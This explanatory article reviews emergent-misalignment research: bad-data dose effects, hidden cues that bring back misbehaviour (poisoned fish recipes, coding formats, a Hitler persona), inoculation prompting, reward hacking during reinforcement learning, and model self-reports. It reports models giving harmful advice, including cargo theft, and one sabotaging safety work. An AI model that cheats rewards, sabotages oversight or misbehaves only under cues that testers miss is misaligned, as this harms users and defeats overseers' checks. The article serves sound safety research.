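GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice for these experiments on request. Real training data is more likely to contain human mistakes, so Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on flawed material written by people, including vulnerable functions from public software and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. For comparison, they used secure functions, correct solutions and other harmless human answers.

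After only five to ten training steps, GPT-4o began to give misaligned answers, but it became incoherent at the same time. Bad human data produced only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and not in every comparison. Among models with no more than 5% incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every data set. The toxic persona feature, which had been very active after training on synthetic bad advice, was not very active here.

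Many of the flagged answers were borderline incoherent. One model, trained on harmless Python functions, gave 2% misaligned and 8% incoherent answers. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance", which is poor advice but hardly malicious. The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between questions. The grader flagged 28% of the model's answers to the lawn question and 8% of its answers to each of two others. If the model answered all 44 questions equally often, those three account for about half of its misaligned answers.

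Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite four of the human data sets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were hard to notice, but models trained on the rewritten answers were less incoherent and less misaligned. The researchers suspect the problems came from training on text unlike anything the model would write itself. Bad content is a less likely cause, because the rewrites kept the content and still helped. Vetter and colleagues' comparison of human documents with synthetic answers also supports the researchers' explanation.

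Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause true emergent misalignment, particularly if the data is more plainly malicious. But the 25% threshold for health advice comes from fluent, synthetic errors and may not apply to ordinary human mistakes.

### A threshold at half the data?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of bad data more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. A model then graded the answers to 100 new questions in the same field and to unrelated questions that tested for emergent misalignment. The table gives the results for obviously wrong financial advice.

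| Share of wrong advice | Excellent financial answers | Dangerous financial answers | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 51 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 72 | 22.5% |

The paper contradicts itself about the effects of small amounts of wrong data. According to its abstract, 10–25% wrong data dramatically harms performance in the field but not moral alignment. The results section describes the effect on both as insignificant. The discussion says that dangerous and misaligned answers increased by an order of magnitude. The figures above support the results section on danger, since no answers were dangerous or harmful at 10% or 25%.

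Excellent answers did become much rarer, but wrong data is unlikely to be the main reason. Their number fell from 89 to 16 with the smallest amount of wrong data, then hardly changed as that amount rose fivefold. Fine-tuning itself may have made the answers plainer or shorter. Ouyang and colleagues can't check this, because they never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data. The point labeled 100% correct in their graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

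They also conclude that models need at least 50% correct data to perform reliably. But they tested at a temperature of zero, which hides the less likely answer and could help produce a threshold near 50%. If the first word decides whether the advice is good or bad, a model that has learned to give bad advice 40% of the time would never give it in this test, and one that has learned to give it 60% of the time would always give it. The rise in the table is more gradual than that, so temperature can't explain all of it, but testing at zero could hide a lot of bad behaviour when less of the training data is bad.

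The temperature may also explain why Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, while Ouyang and colleagues found none even at 90%.

The paper also calls for caution because its table of moral alignment for health repeats the finance figures line for line. Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data to AI developers and so stands to benefit from the paper's message that careful data curation is essential. The results are reasonable evidence that mostly wrong data makes a model dangerous in the field the data covers, but they are too unreliable to show how much wrong data a developer can tolerate.

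### A new character or a damaged model

Any of this training could have caused general damage to the models. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning. A chat model that forgot part of its safety training might recommend something dangerous without having taken on a malicious character. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers studying emergent misalignment have seldom examined this possibility thoroughly, although some studies check that scores on standard ability tests have not fallen.

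Researchers repeated two earlier experiments with Llama 3.1 8B to see how much misalignment harmless data can produce. They fine-tuned one copy on unpopular aesthetic preferences and another on unusual scatological material. Among answers that passed a coherence test, 5.88% of the first copy's and 4.52% of the second's counted as misaligned, so removing garbled answers doesn't remove the problem.

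The misalignment rate also depended heavily on the scoring rules. It ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different versions of the judging model and different treatment of borderline scores. If a study of a similar model attributes a 5% misalignment rate to bad data, readers can't tell whether the flaws in the data contributed to it. A rate of 40% would be much harder to explain by other causes.

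The harmless baseline from one experiment can't be subtracted from the results of every other. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on correct advice. But correct advice is close to what GPT-4o would have written anyway, so their result doesn't show how the model would respond to odd but harmless data.

The baseline also does not prove that general damage is the cause. People who defend strange tastes or dwell on excrement may be more inclined to provoke others, and a model could have learned that association from its pretraining text. The model could then treat even harmless material of this kind as evidence about the Assistant's character, and the 5.88% would reflect a slight change of persona.

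The dose experiments seem to show both damage to the model and a change in its character. Training on junk tweets weakened reasoning and the handling of long texts, and ten times the original instruction data didn't restore them, so damage is a good description of at least part of the effect. Training on human data made GPT-4o's answers garbled and misaligned at the same time, with little activity in the toxic persona feature, which also looks more like disruption than a new character.

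By contrast, the model trained on synthetic insecure code recovered quickly when retrained on secure code, as OpenAI reported. Wang and colleagues found that a similarly small amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, also reduced its misalignment to 0.5%. After longer retraining, the copy retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. The broad misbehaviour was therefore easier to reverse than the narrow habit that had caused it. We would expect this if the model had kept its abilities and its good character, and it is difficult to explain by forgetting. The comparison with the brain-rot study is rough, though, because the models and the kinds of training also differed.

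Researchers could settle the matter with better controls, by training copies of one model on equal amounts of three kinds of data: wrong advice, correct advice on the same questions, and odd but harmless answers. The harmless answers should be as unlikely under the original model as the wrong advice, which researchers can check by comparing the training loss on each before fine-tuning. They would then repeat the experiment with different amounts of data, using the same learning rate and several random seeds.

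If only wrong advice raised harmful answers well above the baseline, while ability scores and the share of garbled answers stayed the same, general damage to the model would be a poor explanation. If harmless but odd training data produced a similar curve, the advice's unfamiliarity would matter more than its content. Gupta and colleagues recommend including at least one control with harmless, odd data, testing general ability before and after training, and checking the judging model against human labels.

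Researchers could also weaken the toxic persona feature in each copy and, for comparison, a random feature of similar strength. If harm came from a changed character, weakening the persona feature should reduce it more than weakening the random one. Even then, ordinary ability tests could miss the persona collapse that Costa and Vicente propose.

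## Experiments in which a cue brings back the bad behaviour

In the dose experiments, researchers mostly asked models questions unrelated to the bad data. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles that data would pass such a test. Researchers check for this conditional misalignment by training a model on bad examples that share some feature, then asking it the same questions with and without a reminder of that feature.

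### Poisoned fish recipes

For their recipe experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used language models to write recipes for 3,000 fish or seafood dishes and 3,000 other dishes. Every fish recipe contained something dangerous, presented as an ordinary ingredient or step. The baked cod, for example, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were dangerous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish, so the presence of fish always predicted a dangerous recipe.

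The researchers took eight questions from earlier work on emergent misalignment, wrote a sea-themed version of each, and collected 100 answers to every version. The table gives the three results they highlight for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisoned recipes.

| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
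| Inviting historical figures to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The model also gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about recipes. Evans told Qureshi that when someone asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, the model suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. The cue therefore seems to bring out a generally bad character.

The counts behind these percentages are small. If the figures describe a single model, there were about 13 harmful answers with the sea theme and none without it, after discards. If the theme made no difference, each harmful answer would be equally likely to come from either version, and all 13 would come from the sea-themed version about 1 time in 8,000. The real odds are less extreme, because the researchers chose these three questions out of eight. Some sea-themed questions may also lead any model to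 give worse answers, and testing a copy trained on safe fish recipes would show how large that effect is.

The paper's appendix reports that GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes, and more as that share grew. This conflicts with the main text, which says that ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers in any of the mixtures. Sea-themed questions still drew more misaligned answers than ordinary ones, so the cue mattered for both models.

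### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

Real training data combines kinds of text that differ far more than recipes for fish and beef, so Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat requests and GPT-4.1's helpful answers to them. They tested the models on the same eight questions, first alone and then with a system prompt that asked for each answer inside a short piece of Python. A system prompt is a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation. The questions were still about topics such as boredom or a dinner party, but the format now resembled the insecure code.

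| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

When the questions lacked the coding format, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. A developer who tested the models only with these ordinary questions would have approved nearly all of them.

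In GPT-4o, raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased misalignment by less than three percentage points. This fits the Bayes calculation for cues. All the code in these mixtures was insecure, so a prompt that looks like a coding task points to the bad data however many harmless conversations the mixture contains. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, so the format of a request did not indicate which would follow. Their finding that mild misalignment appeared at 75% insecure code is therefore weak evidence about mixtures in which the bad examples have their own format.

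Averages also hide large differences between questions. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding format peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell as the share of bad code rose. To check this, the researchers trained six copies of the model at each of three mixtures. The confidence intervals for the peak and the trough did not overlap, but the researchers have no detailed explanation for the pattern. A developer who tests only the model trained on the highest share of bad data may therefore miss the worst answers to a given question.

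Other reminders of programming also raised misalignment, including half-finished code with a blank to fill in and, to a lesser degree, a note that the user was a professional programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, behaved much like the OpenAI models. When the researchers replaced the insecure code with bad advice about computer security, asking the model to explain things to a beginner, as many real users do, was enough to bring out misaligned answers.

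### A cue without any good data

In these mixtures, the models could have learned the cue from the contrast between good and bad examples. Saxena removed the contrast by fine-tuning three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, only on bad medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between two tags. When Saxena then asked the models unrelated questions, 0.0% to 1.0% of the answers were misaligned without this instruction, and 12.2% to 22.8% were misaligned with it. Adding harmless medical examples to the training data barely changed these results.

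Saxena calls this semantic containment and concludes that a cue can confine the harm without any good data. But the models had already seen plenty of good behaviour without the tags during post-training, which may have supplied the contrast.

Reworded cues also brought back the bad behaviour. With two rephrased versions of the tag instruction, one model's misalignment rate fell from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%, still far above its rate without any instruction. In another test, every training request asked the model to begin with a set phrase about a duck. Three new duck phrases produced rates between 15.0% and 23.8%, compared with 17.5% for the original. Saxena takes this as evidence that models respond to the meaning of a cue, but the control had no instruction at all. A phrase about a horse might have worked just as well, which would mean the cue was the request for a set opening, whatever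 its subject.

Misalignment was less confined to the cue for risky financial advice, where 6.3% to 16.3% of answers were misaligned even without it. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model can't easily keep the bad advice separate. These figures are less precise than those for medicine. The paper lists 400 answers per condition, but all its finance and sports percentages match multiples of 1.25, which suggests only 80. Saxena also worked alone, and trained only a small set of added parameters. Training the whole model might give different results.

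### Repairing a model with good data

A developer who discovers bad behaviour after training may try to correct it with good examples. After its repair with 120 examples of secure code, OpenAI described models with emergent misalignment as easy to "re-align". (The full paper by Wang and colleagues reports a remaining 0.1% misalignment, which came from one ambiguous answer.)

Dubiński and colleagues tried the same kind of repair with much more data, using helpful conversations instead of secure code. After training on 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Under the coding format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions, and these came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers.

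The repair had clearly removed most of the bad behaviour, since 0.41% of 800 answers per model is about three. The paper describes the misalignment on the two questions as substantial, but even if those two questions produced all the bad answers, their average rate was under 2%. The bad behaviour still depended on the cue. The researchers found a similar pattern in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples, and with good examples from a different source. Evans pointed out to Qureshi that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many people if a billion used the model, though here the risk would fall mainly on users whose prompts resembled coding.

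These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI tested its repaired model only with ordinary questions. The kind of good data also differed. Secure code gives a model new evidence about what it should do in a coding task, whereas helpful conversations don't. One might therefore expect secure code to weaken a coding cue more quickly, but neither study tested this. Wang and colleagues say that their result on repair applies only to this type of misalignment, and in a wider set of tests some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

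### Inoculation prompting

Developers can't always remove bad examples, because they may not know which ones are bad or may need something else that the examples teach. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as requested or allowed. Developers leave the instruction out once the model is in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated prompts. When the researchers put an instruction to speak Spanish before every training example, the model afterwards answered in English, often still in capitals. They also trained it on a set of answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and it then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they put the instruction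 before only the Spanish examples, it reliably answered in French.

Their explanation is that an example changes a model less if the model already expected it. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the training penalty is 4.6, and training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If an instruction raises that probability to 99%, the penalty falls to 0.01 and training barely changes the model. The persona selection model leads to the same prediction.

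To study emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. This greatly reduced misalignment after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and on answers that expressed odd tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so inoculation had prevented the broader change of character but not the narrow habit. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect, which supports the idea that the instruction must make the bad behaviour expected.

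In a further test, the researchers taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model it was Bob then worked about as well as telling it to speak Spanish. The same approach worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

### When the inoculation becomes a cue

If a model sees bad behaviour only alongside a certain instruction, the instruction may itself become the cue. Tan and colleagues noticed that a system prompt about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. (Their paper describes it as a prompt about insecure code in one place and about secure code in another.)

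Dubiński and colleagues tested this on eight copies of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on insecure code with the malicious instruction. Harmless system prompts, such as requests for honesty or truth-seeking, led these models to give misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers especially often when the prompt told them not to worry about offending people, which closely resembles the instruction that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

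Training on insecure code that the user requests for an educational purpose, which had seemed safe in the original experiments, causes a similar problem. The user's explanation works like an inoculation prompt because it gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on this data was almost never misaligned on ordinary questions. When the researchers presented the questions as preparation for a class, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, while copies trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect of the cue can differ greatly between models trained on the same data.

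Training on the 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography gave the most erratic results. Here, the questions about those facts all asked for an unusual answer format, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then inoculated ten copies by training them with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This failed in one copy, which they excluded. Most of the others rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so almost every time when given the instruction again.

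Other instructions also brought back the Hitler persona, including one to be funny in role-play and one never to adopt an unexpected character. The effect varied greatly between copies of the model that differed only in the random seed used for training. With the instruction to be funny, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known historical person might, suppressed the persona in every copy, and only close paraphrases of that prompt brought it back. Developers therefore can't assume they can guess the cue from the instruction they used.

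Inoculation prompts may also involve a trade-off. In a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, the prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use were also the strongest triggers for it when he used them again later.

### Training on a model's own answers

In most of these experiments, the bad answers were off-policy, meaning that another model wrote them. On-policy answers come from the model being trained. If that model already gives wrong answers when instructed to, training it on those answers should change it less than training it on another model's.

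To test this, Dubiński and colleagues asked models for confident wrong answers to trivia questions, such as "Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun". A model learns almost nothing from exact samples of its own output, so they used an arbitrary rule to make the data slightly different from what the model would normally write, discarding every answer that contained a word beginning with "a". They also collected on-policy versions of insecure code and bad security advice, where the user's request gave an educational reason for the bad answer.

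The table shows misalignment on unrelated questions when the cue was present. The cue was the inoculation prompt itself for the trivia data and a mention of preparing class materials for the other data.

| Model and bad data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
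| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. The researchers also sorted wrong trivia answers from five models into five groups by how likely the model being trained was to have written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the cue rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with the fourth group, then fell slightly with the least likely answers. Qwen3-32B showed a similar rise, from 2.7% to 15.8%. Unfamiliar training text therefore seems to strengthen the cue's effect, just as unfamiliar human-written text made GPT-4o more incoherent in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

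Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment in one model but not the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the cue was 3.1% when the examples included reasoning about why a wrong answer was appropriate, and 6.3% when the researchers removed that reasoning from the same examples. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment was 17.0% with the reasoning, no better than after earlier training without it.

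### Cheating during reinforcement learning

These were all small fine-tuning experiments. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), provides the evidence closest to how developers train commercial models. Its models learned to earn rewards by cheating, known as reward hacking, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and this led to wider misconduct. Evans told Qureshi that one such model tried to sabotage the work when Anthropic ran it on a real codebase for safety research.

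MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared in tests that also resembled chats, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the models carried out tasks as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The difference between chatting and carrying out a task acted as the cue, though nobody had planted one, such as a fish or a special format.

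Inoculation worked better than the safety training. Telling the models during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the technique when training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it may have worked so well because the models learned from their own answers, which included reasoning, and because cheating on a coding task may have a weaker association with evil than writing insecure code or posing as Hitler. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote finished attempts to include the permission to cheat and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially in agent tasks.

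But the tests that found the 75% to 90% reduction did not include the permission to cheat. They show how an inoculated model behaves in normal use, but not whether similar instructions would bring back the misconduct.

### Good data that causes misconduct elsewhere

The experiments described so far all used training data with something wrong in it, or facts chosen to point to a villain. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used answers that were appropriate in context. For example, it makes sense for a farmer to select breeding animals by sex. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 such questions and answers at a time. They then asked the models about situations in which the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing between men and women at work.

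| Appropriate behaviour in the training data | Subject of the test | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing dangerous acts factually | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The physical safety results are the weakest, because the two Llama models already did badly and got worse by only about six percentage points. In all three cases, most of the harm was confined to the matching subject, whereas general damage from fine-tuning would have affected other subjects too. Models trained on animal breeding treated women and men far less fairly but were hardly less careful with physical safety, and no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions.

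The models seem to have carried a rule from one context into another. Bakman and colleagues found that questions about breeding animals and questions about hiring people produced similar internal activity before training, and that training changed both in similar ways. When they applied the average change from the training questions to an original model, it gave more misaligned answers to the test questions than when they applied a random change. A villainous persona doesn't explain these results well, because the internal patterns that separated misaligned answers from acceptable ones in the three subjects had almost nothing in common.

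They also tried to reduce the similarity between the two contexts during training, which substantially lowered misalignment in most cases. This supports their explanation, but the models also learned the training answers less well, which may account for part of the improvement. The models' average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in normal training.

Checking each training example for harmful content wouldn't prevent this problem, because each one is harmless. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help with privacy either, even with 4,000 safety examples to 1,000 original ones. But about 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to its starting level. This suggests that good data works best when it comes from the context in which the model misbehaves, which is relevant to repairing models trained on insecure code. A developer has to know that context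 to use this remedy.

The test questions closely mirrored the training questions, so the rates in the table probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Rewording the test questions reduced the effect on privacy but didn't remove it. Bakman and colleagues also found a milder case in Dolly, a public data set. They picked out 391 examples in which the right answer chose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to say which groups of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random examples.

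### Why chance is a poor explanation

If random sampling caused the bad answers, a harmless change to the prompt should leave their rate about the same. Dubiński and colleagues asked six copies of GPT-4o, trained on the mixture with 20% insecure code, eight questions 100 times each, both with and without the coding format. This gave 4,800 answers in each condition, before any discards. The reported rates correspond to more than 1,000 misaligned answers with the format and fewer than 20 without, a gap too large to be due to chance.

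Copies whose training contained no insecure code test whether the coding format alone makes a model answer badly, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format. General damage doesn't fit the results either, because it would have to disappear whenever the researchers removed the format. The best explanation is that the models trained on insecure code had learned to behave differently in contexts that resembled the bad data.

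Chance still affects individual answers. Even with the coding format, more than three quarters of GPT-4o's answers in that mixture were not misaligned.

Real training data is unlikely to contain cues as reliable as these. In the recipe mixtures, every fish recipe was poisoned and no other recipe was. A more realistic experiment would poison most of the fish recipes and a few of the others, then measure how quickly the effect weakens as the cue becomes less reliable. The data sets were also small and mostly written by language models. Apart from the work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

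The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had chosen the bad data. Suppose a cue appears in one of every 1,000 test prompts and leads to a misaligned answer 22% of the time. A tester who didn't know about the cue would need more than 13,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, and would still have to work out what caused it.

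## Questionnaires and self-reports from models trained on bad data

A tester who can't guess which cue brings out bad behaviour could ask the model about itself. A questionnaire takes far less work than running thousands of test prompts, and it might pick up a change of character that ordinary test questions miss. Researchers have had models trained on bad data fill in questionnaires while playing assigned characters, and have asked them to describe themselves. Both methods can detect that training changed something, but neither reliably predicts how a model will behave.

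### Moral questions answered in character

Costa and Vicente looked for signs of persona-model collapse, their term for damage to a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct. They tested the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, along with a copy of each fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code. They gave every version the role-play test that Costa and colleagues had used on ordinary models, in which the model rates 30 moral questions from 0 to 5 as each of 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants.

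After training on insecure code, all four models gave more ratings at the ends of the scale. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which also answered a 44-item personality questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

| GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at either end of the scale, moral questions | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ratings at either end of the scale, personality questions | 30% | 27% | 60% |
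| Cases where repeated moral ratings differed by at least four points, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| Coherence score on open-ended questions | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |

Training on harmless code alone produced more than half of the rise in extreme ratings on the moral questions, but none of the rise on the personality questions. The personality results are therefore stronger evidence that insecure code makes characters more extreme.

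Robustness, the stability of repeated ratings within one persona, fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. The insecure code made the drop about 15 percentage points larger on average, with a range of 11 to 26 across models.

The 15-point gap between a 60% and a 75% loss of robustness is larger than it looks, because robustness is the inverse of the average spread between repeated ratings. A 60% loss makes the spread 2.5 times as wide as before, and a 75% loss makes it four times as wide. For a model with these average losses, harmless code would account for half of the added spread and the bad content for the other half.

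Training on insecure code also made repeated ratings differ by larger amounts. When the ratings weren't all identical, they usually differed by a single point after training on secure code (67% to 71% of cases, depending on the model). After training on insecure code, they differed by two points or more in 49% to 74% of such cases. A tour guide persona that rates its respect for authority 0 and then 5 is not expressing a consistent opinion, but differences of four points or more affected fewer than 4% of GPT-4o's combinations of persona and question.

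Robustness scores differ widely among ordinary models from different developers, so a low score isn't a warning sign by itself. A tester would need to compare it with the same model's score from before the training, and preferably also with the score of a copy given harmless training.

### How far the effect extends

In an earlier version of the work, presented at the ICML conference, Costa and Vicente called these effects "specific to the fine-tuning that induces emergent misalignment". In the current version, they acknowledge that harmless fine-tuning causes much of the instability. They also leave DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the original four models, out of the main analysis. After fine-tuning on either kind of code, DeepSeek answered most open-ended questions with code, and its robustness fell by about 35% in both cases, so the bad content did not add to the drop.

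Costa and Vicente exclude DeepSeek because fine-tuning of any kind disrupted it badly. That is reasonable, but they keep Qwen3, whose coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. Adding DeepSeek to the four models they kept would reduce the average effect of the bad content from 15 points to about 12.

They also trained Qwen3.5 and a smaller model, Qwen3.6, on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Robustness fell by 38% to 47%, compared with 26% after good medical advice, so the extra instability isn't specific to code. Susceptibility, the difference between personas' average ratings, rose by only 4% to 16%, compared with an average of 70% after insecure code. Several of these rises could be due to chance. They trained the models more gently in this experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

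### Collapse, general damage or a new character

To check for general damage, Costa and Vicente gave all four models 228 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, without any persona. None showed a detectable loss of accuracy after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower, which could be chance, though a test this short could also miss a small real loss.

They then gave all three versions of GPT-4o a shuffled table that matched the letters A to F with the numbers 0 to 5, and asked for the number next to one letter. All three answered correctly 300 times out of 300. The model trained on insecure code could still follow an instruction to reply with a particular number, so its erratic ratings must have another cause.

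MMLU can miss damage that affects longer answers. After training on insecure code, Qwen3 had a coherence score of only 51.2 but showed no clear loss on MMLU. GPT-4o is the more convincing case because its open-ended answers remained coherent while its role-play became unstable.

To test whether the Assistant had also turned into a villain, which instability in role-play can't show, Costa and Vicente had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept their high ratings for care and fairness and raised their ratings for other values, such as loyalty and authority, a pattern that none of the eight characters matched.

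Costa and Vicente interpret the uniformly high ratings as a collapse of the Assistant persona, which no longer distinguishes between moral values. But each value's score is an average of ratings, so a model that had picked up a habit of answering 4 or 5 to everything would produce the same pattern. So would a model playing a villain who lies about its values.

Their remaining evidence comes from inside Qwen3. They recorded its internal activity after prompts describing 1,000 personas and measured how many independent directions the differences between personas covered. The participation ratio is

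PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

where λ_i is the amount of variation along direction i. If personas vary equally along four directions, with λ = 4 for each, the ratio is 4. In the model's final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower than in the original after insecure code and about 3.5% lower after secure code. Moving every persona the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged, so such a shift can't explain the result.

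This evidence is weak because Costa and Vicente trained only one copy of Qwen3 on each kind of code, so another pair of training runs might not show the same difference. The difference was also small when averaged over all 94 layers, at half a percentage point.

The ratio can also fall without the model losing any distinctions. In the example above, suppose variation along one direction rises from 4 to 13 and the other three stay the same. The ratio falls from 4 to 2.9, although the personas are now further apart. A model that exaggerated the difference between good and evil characters could show this pattern, and it might also give more extreme ratings. The questionnaire results are good evidence that insecure code disrupts role-play more than secure code does, but they don't yet show that the model's characters have merged.

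### What questionnaires measure in a model

The collapse hypothesis also depends on what a model's ratings mean. People's answers to a good questionnaire help predict how they behave elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of eight open models.

Researchers gave the models standard questionnaires about values and personality. They also took 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits. They calculated how likely each model was to write each reply, then ranked the model's values and traits by the probability of the replies linked to them.

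Two questionnaires on the same subject ranked a model's values or traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities were only 0.11 to 0.31. The replies don't explain the low correlations, since people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues attribute the models' consistency partly to the wording of the questions. If one question asks about helping others and another about caring for people nearby, a model can detect that the two are related and give both the socially desirable answer. When the researchers rewrote questions to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

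Telling a model to play someone from a demographic group changed its questionnaire answers much as one would expect from real people, but did not change its reply probabilities in the same way. If the same is true of Costa and Vicente's personas, a model whose ratings are unstable when it plays a persona might not be equally unstable in conversation.

One objection is that questionnaires about human personality measure the wrong things in language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The questionnaire was highly reliable by the usual standards. Related items gave closely related scores (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1), and scores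 hardly changed between repeats.

Contreras then had 151 people rate the models' answers to ordinary requests. Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09. The result for caution is especially informative because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Their reliability was 0.62, so even a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of only about 0.79 (√0.62), but the actual correlation was −0.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

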